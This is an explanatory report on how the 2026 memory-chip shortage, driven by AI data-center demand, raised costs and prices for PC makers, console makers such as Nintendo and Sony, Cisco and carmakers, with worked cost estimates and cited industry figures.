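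ASUS expected to do better than its rivals. Its finance chief, Nick Wu, cited its expensive product range and its relationships with suppliers, according to PC Gamer's *Asus thinks 'high-end brand value and high-end product mix' will help it*. Borecraft's *Asus posts record Q1 on AI server tailwind* reports that AI servers helped the company reach record revenue in the first quarter, but its gross margin fell to 13.8% from 15.5% a year earlier and its operating profit fell 8%. Its price increases were apparently not keeping up with its costs.

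Liao forecast that ASUS would ship about 10% more PCs in the first half, fairly close to the 8% increase calculated from IDC's quarterly figures. Samson Hu, the co-chief executive, also expected growth of about 10% for the whole year but warned that further price increases could hurt demand from the third quarter, TrendForce reported. ASUS shipped 13% fewer PCs in the third quarter than a year earlier.

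### HP and the $600 laptop

On HP's February earnings call, finance chief Karen Parkhill said memory and storage would make up 35% of the company's PC production costs, up from 15–18% in the last quarter of its 2025 financial year, according to Channel Dive. The 35% was an estimate for the whole 2026 financial year, though some accounts describe the increase as happening within a single quarter. Memory costs had doubled in one quarter, and HP expected them to rise further.

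Suppose the parts for a $600 laptop cost $450, which leaves $150 for assembly, shipping, the maker and the shop. If the other parts cost the same as before, HP's percentages give these amounts:

| | Starting from 15% | Starting from 18% |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and storage before | $68 | $81 |
| Other parts | $382 | $369 |
| Memory and storage at 35% | $206 | $199 |
| All parts after | $588 | $568 |

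Memory and storage cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as before, and the laptop's parts as a whole cost 26–31% more. If the laptop still sold for $600, only $12–32 would be left for everything other than parts, down from $150. The price would have to rise to $718–738 to restore the $150, or to $757–785 for the maker and the shop to keep their percentage margins.

TrendForce estimated that processors and memory together rose from 45% of a laptop's parts cost in the first quarter of 2025 to 58% a year later. If the cost of the other parts did not change, the total parts cost rose 31%, close to the HP example. TrendForce thought retail prices could rise by nearly 40% if brands and distributors kept their margins.

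Arnold Su of ASUS India gave a much lower starting point, saying that memory and storage had gone from about 5% of a laptop's cost to more than 20–30%. If the other parts cost the same, memory and storage would have to cost nearly five times as much to reach 20% and about eight times as much to reach 30%. *PC shipments fall to Q1 2023 levels* (Gibson, 2026) quotes Gartner as saying that DRAM costs rose fivefold in the year to the second quarter, which roughly fits the bottom of Su's range but not the top.

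HP signed long-term agreements, added suppliers, changed its product mix and raised prices, according to StatementDog's *惠普 (HPQ) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. HP kept its profit forecast for the year but expected profit near the bottom of the range.

### Dell, Lenovo and the other responses

Dell raised prices for business customers by 10–30% from December 17, 2025, before ASUS did, as TrendForce reported. Lenovo told customers that all its quotations would expire on January 1, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Is Making Your Next Laptop More Expensive*, and reportedly raised prices across its whole range on January 5. When ASUS's new prices took effect, one leading Taiwanese retailer added about NT$6,000 ($188) to laptops from Acer, HP, Dell, MSI and Gigabyte without waiting for each brand to announce an increase.

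Makers also limited how long they would commit to a price. ASUS focused on orders it could deliver within a quarter, because with a later delivery it might end up selling a computer for less than the parts cost. Framework, a small company that makes repairable laptops, raised the price of at least one system every month from November 2025 to February 2026, according to Ars Technica's *DIY PC maker Framework has needed monthly price hikes* (2026).

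Large companies could soften the price increases with stockpiles. Lenovo said in late 2025 that it held about 50% more memory than usual. The extra stock protected it for a while, but not for the whole shortage, which its chief executive expected to last through at least the end of 2026. Several computer makers also looked at using Chinese memory.

PC makers can also save money by putting less memory in each machine. Windows Central's *PC shipments plunged in early 2026* reports that Microsoft began offering its Surface Laptop with only 8 gigabytes, while its flagship Surface PCs cost $500 more than at launch. At the October 2026 contract price of about $52 for a two-gigabyte DDR5 chip, cutting a laptop from 16 gigabytes to 8 saves about $208, compared with about $35 a year earlier.

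Less memory makes it harder to sell "AI PCs", which are supposed to run AI models on the computer itself. IDC argued in February that these machines had delivered little so far, and that cutting their memory would limit both the models they could run and how much data those models could handle at once.

Going back to DDR4 did not help much. In October 2026 the benchmark DDR4 chip cost $27.50 per gigabyte, slightly more than DDR5 at about $26. DDR4 and DDR5 also need different motherboards, so a maker cannot swap one for the other without changing the design. DDR4 mainly saved money for people who already owned some and could reuse it.

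Some makers gave up on cheaper models. Digitimes reported that MSI planned to give scarce parts to gaming and business computers, although low-end and mid-range products had historically made up more than 30% of its portfolio. IDC said the $400 laptop no longer made financial sense. Gartner expected laptops under $500 to become unprofitable within about two years.

Apple was an exception at first. Its long-term contracts kept its costs steadier, and it cut the price of the MacBook Air in Taiwan by NT$2,000 ($63) in November 2025. It later launched the MacBook Neo, a cheaper laptop that put pressure on Windows PC makers. In June, IDC (2026) said this competition was keeping some low-cost laptops on sale, such as Dell's $699 XPS 13. But Apple also raised its Mac prices that month.

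### PC shipments in 2026

IDC's forecasts for PC shipments in 2026 got worse over the year, as they did for phones:

- **Late 2025:** a fall of 2.4%, according to ChannelLife.
- **December 2025:** a fall of up to 8.9% in the worst scenario.
- **February 2026:** a fall of 11.3%. Gartner was forecasting a little over 10% at about the same time.
- **December 2026:** a fall of 13.9%, to 255 million PCs, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026).

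IDC now expects shipments to fall another 11.2% in 2027, to 227 million, before growing 4% in 2028.

The next table shows the year-over-year change in shipments. The figures for the first two quarters are IDC's preliminary ones, from *PC Market Enters Volatile Year with Confidence* (Bouchard and Ngatia, 2026) and *PC Market Runs Low on RAM to Grow* (Ubrani and Bouchard, 2026). The third-quarter figures are Gartner's, as Gibson reported them.

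| Maker | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo | +8.6% | −2.1% | −22.4% |
| HP | −4.9% | −9.0% | −30.9% |
| Dell | +7.7% | −5.0% | −25.4% |
| Apple | +9.1% | +10.1% | −7.1% |
| ASUS | +17.1% | +0.2% | −13.0% |
| Whole market | +2.5% | −4.9% | −22.4% |

IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) puts the third-quarter fall at 20.1%, to 62.7 million PCs, while Gartner counted 55.4 million. The two firms evidently count different sets of machines, but both totals are about 16 million lower than a year earlier.

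IDC predicted that the largest computer makers would take market share from smaller ones because they could get memory more easily. This was broadly true in the first half of the year, but in the third quarter Lenovo only matched the market, HP and Dell did worse, and ASUS and the smaller Acer did better. Gartner attributes part of HP's decline to its reliance on price-sensitive customers.

### Early buying and Windows 11

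Quarterly PC shipment figures, like those for phones, include unsold devices, so they exaggerate the swing in demand. PC makers and shops stocked up early in the year to get ahead of price increases. In India, where shops and businesses bought early, second-quarter shipments grew 12.1% from a year earlier (Shenoy, 2026, *India’s PC Market Grows 12.1% YoY in Q2 2026*). Distributors then spent the third quarter selling what they already had.

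Adding up the first three quarters removes some of this effect. With the second-quarter fall revised to 3.8%, IDC's figures give about 197 million PCs from January to September, down 8% from 214 million a year earlier. The fall in the third quarter alone was 20%. But IDC's full-year forecast leaves only about 58 million for the fourth quarter, probably more than a quarter below the same period of 2025. The early buying therefore seems to have delayed much of the decline.

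Windows upgrades also make the comparison with 2025 difficult. Microsoft ended regular support for Windows 10 in October 2025, and many older computers cannot run Windows 11, so people and companies replaced them. These purchases made 2025 an unusually strong year, and shipments would probably have fallen somewhat in 2026 even if memory had stayed cheap. However, HP said in February that the move to Windows 11 was only about 60% complete, so upgrades were still supporting demand.

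IDC's late-2025 forecast of a 2.4% fall gives a rough idea of what would have happened without the worst of the shortage. The current forecast is 11.5 percentage points lower. Memory accounts for only part of that difference, because the war in the Middle East and the scarcity of processors also contributed.

Spending on PCs held up much better than shipments. In March, Ubrani and Reith (2026) expected the market to grow 1.6% in value, to $274 billion, which implies the average price would rise about 14.5%. By midyear, IDC had raised its forecast for the average price increase to 18.3%. The 2026 average includes computers sold before the largest increases and some with less memory, which may be why it rose less than ASUS's prices.

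Sascha Krohn, ASUS's global director of technical marketing, said prices could take several quarters to come down even after memory becomes easier to get, because no brand wants to be the first to cut them, according to GizChina's *ASUS* (2026). Some discounts may come sooner. IDC said in October that distributors were worried about their unsold stock and might offer promotions, but it did not expect prices to come close to their level of a year before.

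### Crucial and people who build their own PCs

Micron announced in December 2025 that it would close Crucial, its consumer brand for memory modules and SSDs. It said it was doing so to improve supply for its larger customers because demand from data centers was growing quickly. Micron kept supplying shops until February 2026 and said it would continue to honor warranties.

A memory module is a small circuit board with several DRAM chips on it. Most of the brands that PC builders know, such as Corsair and Kingston, buy the chips from Samsung, SK hynix or Micron. Crucial was unusual because it belonged to Micron. Its closure left builders with one less brand to choose from and made them more dependent on companies that have to compete for chips. Micron kept making the chips, so the closure didn't change the total supply of DRAM.

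It is hard to say how much the closure raised prices, because retail memory was already getting more expensive everywhere. If Liao's $94 was a typical starting price for 32 gigabytes, the 4.6-fold rise in the shop price of DDR5 would have brought it to about $430 by September 2026. People who build their own PCs feel these increases more directly than people who buy finished laptops, because they pay the retail price for memory and have no long-term agreement. Framework stopped selling separate memory modules in November 2025.

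Graphics cards use their own type of DRAM, called GDDR, which the same three companies make. PC Gamer reported in March that card prices had been rising quickly, and memory costs suggest that the pressure continued into late 2026. At Counterpoint's average DRAM price for the third quarter, $1.90 per gigabit, the 16 gigabytes on a mid-range or high-end card would cost about $243, up from around $54 a year earlier. Adding only that difference would raise the price of a $500 card to $689. The increase for an 8-gigabyte card would be about $95. These are cost estimates, and GDDR can cost more or less than average DRAM. Shop prices also depend on the supply of cards and on how much profit Nvidia, the card maker and the shop take.

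### Why hard drives sold out

A hard drive stores data as magnetic patterns on spinning discs. Reading a file can take several thousandths of a second, because the drive has to move an arm to the right place and wait for the disc to turn. That is far too slow to feed an AI accelerator, but it's fine for data that a company has to keep but rarely reads, such as old photos, backups and copies of training data. Since hard drives cost much less per gigabyte than SSDs, cloud companies store most of this data on them.

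The AI boom increased the amount of data worth keeping, and only three companies, Western Digital, Seagate and Toshiba, make hard drives. Western Digital said in late January 2026 that it had almost nothing left to sell for the year and had firm orders from its seven largest customers. Seagate had also committed its 2026 output of large data center drives. Both were increasing supply mainly by fitting more data on each drive, not by making many more drives, so they could not respond quickly to a sudden rise in orders.

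The hard drive shortage was separate from the memory chip shortage, but demand from the same customers drove both. The hard drive shortage also added to the demand for large SSDs.

### Cisco's profit warning

Cisco's switches and routers, which carry data within and between offices and data centers, also need memory. In the week of February 9, Cisco reported record quarterly revenue of $15.3 billion, up 10% from a year earlier, according to Channel Dive. But its weak profit outlook caused its worst share price fall in nearly four years.

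A company can sell more and still earn less on each sale if its costs rise after it agrees on a price. Suppose Cisco agrees to sell a customer a $10,000 switch that contains $300 of memory. If the price of memory triples before Cisco builds the switch, Cisco absorbs $600 of extra cost, or 6% of the selling price. Networking customers often plan large projects well in advance, so this risk is greater for network equipment than for a laptop sold from a shop's stock.

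Cisco's chief executive, Chuck Robbins, said the company had already raised prices and was revising its contract terms with customers and resellers to deal with changing component costs. Lenovo had similarly set an end date for its quotations. Such terms can move some of the risk to customers, who may no longer know a project's final price when they approve it.

Mark Patterson, Cisco's finance chief, said he hadn't spoken to any customers who were willing to delay strategic investments in technology. Cisco's customers may be less likely to delay purchases than PC buyers, since a company that needs a new network cannot put it off as easily as a family can keep an old laptop. Cisco's customers were also reacting early, before contract prices for memory rose much further.

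## Game consoles

Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that Nintendo was considering raising the price of the Switch 2. Nintendo did so in Japan in May and in North America and Europe in September. Bloomberg also reported that Sony might delay the next PlayStation to 2028 or 2029, but Sony has not announced a date. Both companies sold over a third fewer of their main consoles in July–September than a year earlier, but the memory shortage is only one of the reasons.

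### Why consoles are exposed

A console keeps the same amount of working memory for its whole life, often about seven years, because developers write their games for exactly that amount. If Sony cut the PlayStation 5's memory, as PC makers did with some laptops, many existing games would not run on it. Storage is easier to cut because a smaller drive just holds fewer games.

Console makers also earn little on the hardware, sometimes selling it at a loss, and make their money on games and subscriptions. Nintendo is more cautious than most. Its president, Shuntaro Furukawa, said in February that it tries to avoid selling consoles at a loss, measured globally rather than by country, according to Nintendo's *Nine Months Financial Results Briefing for Fiscal Year Ending March 2026 (Online)* (2026). Even so, Bloomberg's *Nintendo’s Profit Disappoints Even as Memory Prices Climb* (2026) described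 the Switch 2's margins as "razor-thin" before the higher memory costs arrived.

Console makers commit to prices in advance. On May 8, Nintendo announced the US price that would take effect on September 1, while DRAM contract prices were still rising. Normally, parts get cheaper and mass production gets more efficient over time, which is why consoles used to fall in price as they aged.

Nintendo contributed a little to the shortage. Mochizuki wrote that the Switch 2 added to demand in 2025 because its buyers also bought storage cards.

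### What the extra memory costs

The Switch 2 has 12 gigabytes of LPDDR5X, a type of DRAM used in phones and AI servers, and 256 gigabytes of storage. The PlayStation 5 has 16 gigabytes of GDDR6, the type used in graphics cards, and the current model with a disc drive has one terabyte of storage.

The table estimates how much more these parts cost in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The DRAM estimate uses Counterpoint's average price of $1.90 per gigabit, about 4.5 times the earlier price. The storage estimate is rougher. It assumes that the price of NAND was 7 cents per gigabyte in 2025 and then rose either 2.4-fold, like the shop price of fast SSDs, or 4.4-fold, like NAND makers' revenue per bit.

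| Console | DRAM | Storage | Added cost of DRAM | Added cost of storage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch 2 | 12 GB | 256 GB | $142 | $25–61 | $167–203 |
| Xbox Series S | 10 GB | 512 GB | $118 | $49–122 | $167–240 |
| PlayStation 5, Xbox Series X | 16 GB | 1 TB | $189 | $96–238 | $285–427 |
| Steam Machine | 24 GB | 512 GB | $284 | $49–122 | $333–406 |

The table's $142 figure for the Switch 2 is consistent with TrendForce's contract prices for LPDDR5X. If the price of this memory rose 25% in late 2025, like that of DRAM as a whole, and then followed TrendForce's quarterly figures, 12 gigabytes would cost $115–155 more than a year earlier.

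Nintendo's actual costs have risen much less so far. Nintendo's *Financial Results Explanatory Material* (2026), published on May 8, allows for about ¥100 billion in the year to March 2027 for higher component prices and tariffs combined. That is roughly ¥6,060, or $40 at its assumed exchange rate, for each of the 16.5 million Switch 2 consoles Nintendo forecast it would sell that year.

Much of the difference probably comes from memory that Nintendo had already bought or agreed a price for. Furukawa said in February that the company was holding long-term discussions with suppliers and had components and finished consoles in stock. The table is closer to what a console maker would pay if it bought everything at third-quarter prices. Nintendo's costs will move closer to that level as its stock and older contracts run out. Furukawa warned in May that component prices could affect the following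 year as well.

### From "no decision" to a price increase

On February 3, Furukawa told investors that Nintendo had made no decision on the Switch 2's price. He said memory prices had little effect on hardware profits so far and would have little in the quarter to March, but could affect them if memory stayed expensive through the next financial year. Two weeks later, Mochizuki, citing people familiar with Nintendo's plans, reported that the company was considering a price increase in 2026. Nintendo did not respond to his request for comment.

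The two accounts are compatible, since a company can consider an increase without having decided on one. On May 8 Nintendo announced these new prices:

| Region | Date | Old price | New price | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | May 25 | ¥49,980 | ¥59,980 | 20% |
| United States | September 1 | $449.99 | $499.99 | 11% |
| Europe | September 1 | €469.99 | €499.99 | 6% |

Jiji Press' *Nintendo to Raise Switch 2 Price by 10,000 Yen* (2026) reported that Nintendo had cited soaring memory prices. But according to GamesBeat's *Nintendo says tariffs and memory chip prices could cost $700M*, Furukawa said there was no single cause and named memory and other components, exchange rates and the price of oil. Nintendo expected these costs to last. If it had expected them to fall soon, it could have kept the old price and tried to sell more consoles.

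Furukawa also said the price increase passed on only part of the extra cost, which is plausible. If Nintendo sells 11 million consoles at the new prices by March and receives ¥7,000 more for each, it will take in an extra ¥77 billion, compared with ¥100 billion of added costs.

In early November Nintendo said it was not considering another price increase and could get enough components, according to My Nintendo News' *Nintendo not considering Switch 2 price increase* (2026), relaying a Reuters report. But Furukawa told investors that Nintendo would absorb only a moderate rise in costs and would have to consider new prices if it could no longer keep a "healthy profit structure", according to GamesRadar+'s *Nintendo "bearing" Switch 2 manufacturing costs to avoid price hikes*. He said component prices also affect game cards, the small cartridges that hold Nintendo's games.

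### Memory, tariffs and the yen

The regional differences help to separate the causes. A memory chip costs Nintendo about the same wherever it sells the console, so memory alone would justify a similar increase everywhere. At Nintendo's assumed exchange rates, the increase was about $67 in Japan, $50 in the United States and $35 in Europe. (The Japanese and European prices include sales tax, so Nintendo and the shops receive somewhat less than this.)

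The weak yen probably explains most of the extra increase in Japan. Nintendo pays for most of its parts in dollars, but its Japanese customers pay in yen. The exchange rate averaged ¥144 to the dollar in April–June 2025 and ¥159 a year later, according to the August edition of Nintendo's *Financial Results Explanatory Material* (2026). If a Switch 2 costs a hypothetical $300 to make, that change adds nearly ¥4,500 to its cost in yen, almost half of the ¥10,000 price increase. Nintendo's original price in Japan was also low. At the May exchange rate, it was $318 with tax, compared with $450 before tax in the United States.

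American tariffs do not apply to consoles sold in Japan or Europe, so they cannot directly explain the price increases there. They do not explain the American increase very well either. In April–June 2026, Nintendo recorded about $300 million in refunds of tariffs that the US government had imposed under an emergency powers law. Nintendo had shipped about 6.7 million Switch 2 consoles to the Americas in the previous financial year, so the refunds were worth at most $45 per console. Nintendo said it had mostly absorbed these tariffs itself. It then raised the American price anyway, which suggests that it was more worried about future component costs. But its forecast still included some tariffs, and it has not published a separate figure for memory.

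Tariffs explain Sony's and Microsoft's 2025 price increases better than memory prices do. In the United States, Microsoft raised the Xbox Series X from $500 to $600 in May and to $650 in October, and Sony raised the PlayStation 5 by $50 in August. The August and October increases applied only to the United States, and all three came before most of the rise in memory prices. Sony was still offering the PlayStation 5 at a $100 discount on Black Friday 2025.

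By 2026, memory was a bigger part of the problem for all three companies. GamesRadar+ called Nintendo's price increase in Britain more "merciful" than Sony's and Microsoft's. One possible reason is in the table of added costs: a PlayStation 5 or Xbox Series X has a third more DRAM than a Switch 2 and about four times as much storage.

### Did the higher price hurt Switch 2 sales?

Nintendo sold 6.49 million Switch 2 consoles from April to September 2026, 37% fewer than a year earlier. Moon (2026), in *Switch 2 sales fell by almost 40 percent after Nintendo increased prices*, connects the fall to the new prices, but the timing doesn't fit well:

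- **April–June:** sales fell 34%, to 3.82 million. The old price still applied outside Japan, and the new Japanese price only covered the last five weeks.
- **July–September:** sales fell 41%, to 2.67 million. American and European customers paid the higher price only in September.

The main problem with the comparison is that it measures an ordinary half-year against the Switch 2's launch in June 2025. Nintendo said in August that the console was still selling well for its second year and that sales to Japanese customers had remained solid after the price increase. As with PCs, shops may also have stocked up before the increase and then ordered less.

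The memory shortage does not seem to have limited Nintendo's production. Its president, Shuntaro Furukawa, said in February that he expected no supply constraints in the new financial year, and the company said much the same in November.

Nintendo expected sales to fall from the start. Its forecast of 16.5 million consoles for the year, which takes the price increase into account, is 17% below the 19.86 million sold in the launch year. Kleffmann (2026) reported in *Nintendo (H1 FY27)* that the company kept this forecast in November. To reach it, Nintendo has to sell about 10 million consoles between October and March, 5% more than in the same months a year earlier and at a higher price. That looks ambitious, but its new remake of *Ocarina of Time* may help. The game sold 5.2 million copies in four days, according to the site that published *Nintendo eager to avoid Switch 2 price hike* (Kerr,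 2026).

Nintendo's profits grew despite lower console sales. Operating profit for the half-year rose 49%, to ¥216.5 billion, according to Gamereactor's *Nintendo earnings* (2026). About ¥48 billion of that came from the tariff refund, without which profit would have risen around 16%. Nintendo also sold more games, which are far more profitable than consoles. The weak yen helped too, because it makes foreign earnings worth more in yen, though it also raises the cost of consoles sold in Japan. In July–September, without a new refund of that size, operating profit fell 16%.

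### The PlayStation 5 and its successor

On July 31, Sony said it had secured enough memory for all the PlayStation 5 consoles it expected to sell that financial year (Dent, 2026, *Sony says it has secured enough ram for all the PS5s*). In November, *Sony is selling more PS5 games* (Dent, 2026) described the console as expensive and hard to get. Sony sets its sales target partly by how much memory it can buy at an acceptable price, so it can have enough to meet that target and still leave some customers without a console. The analyst Serkan Toto thought Sony would have done even better with more units of the PlayStation 5 Pro, the most expensive model.

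Sony sold 2.6 million PlayStation 5 consoles in July–September, down 35% from 4 million a year earlier (Kageyama, 2026, *Japan's Sony reports a hefty profit*). Some of this fall is normal for a console released in 2020, but GamesRadar+ reported that sales were also behind those of the PlayStation 4 at the same age. It also reported that American console sales had their weakest July since 2020, and blamed the memory shortage. The Switch 2's US price had not yet changed that month.

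Operating profit in Sony's games division rose 83% in the same quarter (Takahashi, 2026, *Sony's game division profits rose 83% in September quarter*). Sony can earn money from people who already own a PlayStation, so a bad year for console sales does limited damage at first. It loses game sales later, because people who don't buy the console won't buy games for it either.

The shortage also affects when Sony will launch the next PlayStation. In February, Mochizuki, again citing unnamed people, reported that Sony was considering 2028 or even 2029. Sony did not respond to a request for comment. The PlayStation 5 came out seven years after the PlayStation 4, so the usual interval would put the next console in 2027.

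Expensive memory gives Sony a good reason to delay the next PlayStation. A new console needs more memory than the old one, and Sony would have to choose the amount and set a price without knowing how long the shortage will last. If the next PlayStation had 32 gigabytes, twice as much as the PlayStation 5, the DRAM alone would cost about $486 at Counterpoint's average price for the third quarter of 2026. A former head of PlayStation doubted that fans would pay $1,000 for it or for Microsoft's next Xbox, code-named Project Helix. But if Sony waits, it will have to rely for longer on an aging console whose parts have also become more expensive.

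On November 5, Sony's finance chief, Lin Tao, said that development of the PlayStation 6 "is on schedule", according to GamesRadar+'s *PS6 development is "progressing as scheduled," Sony assures*. She expected investment in the console to begin in the financial year starting in April 2027 and to continue afterward. Sony's chief executive has said it has no release date yet because parts are still so hard to get.

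It remains unclear whether Bloomberg was right. Sony could be on schedule for 2028 because it moved the date or because it never planned to launch earlier. The investment timetable makes a launch before late 2027 look unlikely, and the chief executive's remark confirms that the supply of parts is affecting the decision.

### The Steam Machine

Valve, which runs the online game store Steam, announced the Steam Machine, a small PC that connects to a television like a console, in November 2025. Valve planned to release it in early 2026, but higher memory prices delayed it.

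The Steam Machine is especially vulnerable because it has 16 gigabytes of DDR5 and 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, which give it the largest increase in DRAM costs of any machine in the table. Valve also has less reason than Sony to sell hardware at a loss. Buyers can install other software on the Steam Machine and use it as a normal computer, so some might never buy enough games from Valve to cover the loss.

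Valve had one advantage over Nintendo because it had not yet announced a price. It could postpone the launch and set a new price without having to explain an increase to customers. Nintendo had sold nearly 20 million consoles by the time it raised its price, and it needed to keep selling them to give developers a reason to make games for the Switch 2.

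## Carmakers and Tesla's plan to build its own chip factory

Carmakers paid much more for memory in 2026, but they seem to have avoided the widespread factory stoppages some analysts feared. Bosch, the largest maker of car parts, put its extra memory costs at about €2 billion. Tesla and its sister company SpaceX plan to make their own chips at a Texas factory called Terafab. The factory is due to start volume production in the third quarter of 2028 at the earliest, and the companies have not explained how they would make DRAM there.

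### What a car uses memory for

Most of a car's DRAM is in the cockpit and driver assistance computers. The cockpit computer runs the screens, maps and voice control. The driver assistance computer needs working memory for images from several cameras and for the AI model that interprets them. NAND stores the software, maps and any sensor recordings the car keeps.

Bouchaud and S (2025), who study car electronics at S&P Global Mobility, estimate that an average car of the smallest class contained about $24 of DRAM in 2025, and a premium car with advanced driver assistance more than $150. At Counterpoint's average DRAM price for the third quarter of 2025, about $0.42 per gigabit, $24 would buy 7 gigabytes and $150 would buy 44. The cars probably contain less, since chips approved for cars tend to cost more than average.

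Micron gave a much larger figure in 2023, when it said that the average car had 90 gigabytes of memory and would have about three times as much by 2026 (Ismail, 2026, *The Next Car Chip Shortage Is Coming. Blame AI*). Most of that must be storage rather than DRAM, because 90 gigabytes of DRAM would have cost about $300.

The most advanced Chinese electric cars carry far more DRAM than the average car. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Crisis in the Automotive Industry* (2026) lists 64 gigabytes of LPDDR5X for the self-driving chips of XPeng and Li Auto. At average prices, that much DRAM cost about $220 in the third quarter of 2025 and $970 a year later.

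### Why carmakers are weak buyers

Carmakers buy so little memory compared with cloud companies or phone makers that a memory maker could lose all of its car business with little effect on its sales. If the roughly 45 million cars built worldwide in half a year each contained $50 of DRAM, the total would be $2.25 billion, or about 2% of what DRAM makers earned in the second half of 2025.

Cars also use old types of memory. Bouchaud and S expected the ten most common cockpit designs of 2028, and eight of the ten most common driver assistance designs, to use DDR4 or LPDDR4. The three big makers, which supply 88% of the DRAM in cars, are moving away from both. By August 2026 their plans for the automotive versions differed a good deal, according to Counterpoint Research:

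| Maker | Plans for DDR4 and LPDDR4 for cars |
|---|---|
| Micron | Continuing, and quadrupling DDR4 output at its fab in Virginia |
| Samsung | Reportedly ending in the first quarter of 2027, with a possible extension |
| SK hynix | DDR4 production continues through 2026, with no public commitment to carmakers after that |

To use a newer memory chip, a carmaker needs a processor that supports it and a changed circuit board, and the manufacturer then has to test the whole unit for heat, cold and vibration. Bouchaud and S thought two years was enough time for the move to LPDDR5 if everyone started at once. But Nvidia also puts the newer versions of LPDDR5 in its server racks, so carmakers that switch are competing more directly with AI data centers for memory.

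Unlike the makers of cheap phones, carmakers can afford higher memory prices, because doubling the price of a $24 part makes no difference to whether a car is worth building. Bouchaud and S therefore expected carmakers to get the volume they needed in 2026 and 2027, provided they paid as much per wafer as other customers. They were more worried about 2028, when they expected the older types of memory to become unavailable at any price.

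### The warnings

In October 2025, S&P Global (2025) expected longer waits and higher prices for carmakers but no immediate shortage. By December, Bouchaud and S wrote that buyers were buying up the available DRAM. They forecast that prices in new contracts would rise 70–100% in 2026, adding $17–24 to a small car and at least $105–150 to a premium one. They did not expect this to reduce car production, apart from occasional disruption caused mainly by panic buying.

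Others were more alarmed:

- Matthew Beecham, also of S&P Global, said the price increases would probably cause "panic buying and production disruptions across the industry", according to CarExpert.
- The bank UBS warned in January that the shortage could start to disrupt carmakers in the second quarter, and said that prices of some parts had already more than doubled, as IBS Electronics' *DRAM Shortage Risk Emerges for Automakers as AI Pulls Supply* (2026) reported. It considered Tesla and Rivian more exposed than older carmakers because they rely more on automated driving.
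- MS Hwang of Counterpoint told Mochizuki in February that there were already signs of panic buying among carmakers.

Sherry House, Ford's finance chief, said on February 11 that the company believed it had enough supply but was seeing "pressure on pricing", which it had included in its plans. Ismail said few other large carmakers had publicly discussed the problem by then.

Some of the alarm probably came from the pandemic shortage of car chips, which cut production by more than 10 million cars in 2021. That shortage mostly involved cheap control chips found in almost every car. Noble's *A new microchip shortage is looming. Automakers are racing to prepare* explains that DRAM is concentrated in screens and driver assistance. A DRAM shortage should therefore affect expensive cars most.

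### Higher costs, few known stoppages

In June 2026, American carmakers joined retailers, electronics companies and medical device makers in a letter warning the US government that the shortage could sharply raise consumer prices and disrupt supply chains, according to TechNews' *搶不到記憶體 美汽車、消費電子產業籲政府解決* (2026).

The effect on prices became visible in July, when General Motors warned of large cost increases and the Chinese carmaker BYD raised its prices for driver assistance by 20% (Morales, 2026, *AI memory shortage is now increasing the price of cars*). Other carmakers were absorbing the cost or looking for safer supply (Huang, 2026, *AI memory squeeze pushes automakers to shield supply chains*). Shortages were worse in China, where cars with large screens and automated driving have spread quickly.

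Factory stoppages were probably much rarer than feared. Counterpoint Research's August review describes price increases, new contracts and redesigns, but no factories that had to stop for lack of memory. Yicai Global's *Rising Memory, Chip Prices Eat Into China's Auto Industry Profits* doesn't describe any either, although it covers a November forum where car executives had every reason to complain about stoppages. Neither source mentions carmakers removing features to save memory. Individual plants may have had short interruptions, but a shortage on the scale of 2021's would have been hard to miss.

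The optimists at S&P were roughly right about production, but they underestimated prices. Counterpoint Research discusses a 300% increase in DRAM costs over a year, three to four times what Bouchaud and S&P expected. Such an increase would add $72 to the cost of a small car with $24 of DRAM and $450 to the cost of a premium car with $150 of DRAM. Counterpoint considers the effect on the total cost of a car unwelcome but "not huge".

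Bosch gives higher figures. At the November forum, Wu Yongqiao, who runs its automated driving business in China, said that higher prices for DDR memory had added about €2 billion to the whole group's costs. (The group also makes household appliances and power tools, so not all of this is for cars.) Yicai Global reports Bosch's estimates of the added cost per car in 2027, which cover memory, circuit boards and a common type of capacitor together:

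| Type of car | Added cost in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Gasoline car with basic driver assistance | $300–450 |
| Electric car with some advanced features | $600–1,200 |
| Car with a high-end cockpit chip and advanced driver assistance | $1,500–3,000 |
| Car with the best available systems | $3,000–3,750 |

Memory prices alone can't easily explain the largest of these. At average third-quarter prices, the 64 gigabytes in a top self-driving computer would cost about $970, and even with a second set of the same size for the cockpit, the total would be only about $1,950. Storage, circuit boards and capacitors would have to account for the rest, unless Bosch expects memory to become much more expensive in 2027. Bosch sells these systems to carmakers, so it benefits if they accept that higher prices are unavoidable.

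Smaller amounts can still hurt in China, where carmakers have been cutting prices for years. The average new energy car, a category that includes electric cars and plug-in hybrids, sold for about CNY154,000 ($23,100) in October. Companies that build complete vehicles had a profit margin of 1.5% in the first half of the year, or about $350 on a car at that price. Bosch's estimate for an ordinary electric car is $600–1,200. A carmaker then has to raise prices, find savings elsewhere or lose money on the car. Raising prices is risky because demand was already weak, with retail sales of conventional passenger vehicles down 22.3% in the first ten months.

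### Preparing for 2027

Micron signed long-term agreements with Ford and General Motors, and with parts makers including Denso, Harman and Hyundai Mobis. Counterpoint Research doubts that these agreements protect carmakers from high prices, because prices in memory contracts often move with the market. The extra DDR4 that Micron's Virginia fab began making in May should also help, and Micron expected to have the output approved for customers by the end of 2026. BYD owns part of the Chinese DRAM maker CXMT and has begun using its chips.

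The memory shortage could be worse in 2027 than in 2026. Cloud and AI companies have reserved most of the DRAM for 2027, leaving other customers with 60–70% of what they requested, according to TrendForce data cited by Yicai Global. The true shortfall is likely to be smaller than 30–40%, because hoarding has probably inflated some of those requests. If carmakers did need everything they requested, they would have to build fewer cars or put less memory in them.

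### The "chip wall"

Elon Musk's best-known remark about the shortage is "We've got two choices: hit the chip wall or make a fab." Mochizuki dated it to late January 2026 but didn't say where Musk made it. According to Bloomberg, Musk said it on a podcast with Peter Diamandis, founder of the X Prize Foundation, not on Tesla's January 28 earnings call.

Musk made the same argument more plainly on the call, saying Tesla would have to build "a very big fab that includes logic, memory and packaging, domestically". (Logic chips are processors, and packaging is joining finished chips together.) Memory was only one part of this plan, though Mochizuki described it as a plan for a memory factory. Musk did say that memory might be "an even bigger limiter than AI logic", a remark IDC reprinted in *The Role of Silicon, Enabling Technologies, and Networking in AI-Ready Infrastructure* (2026).

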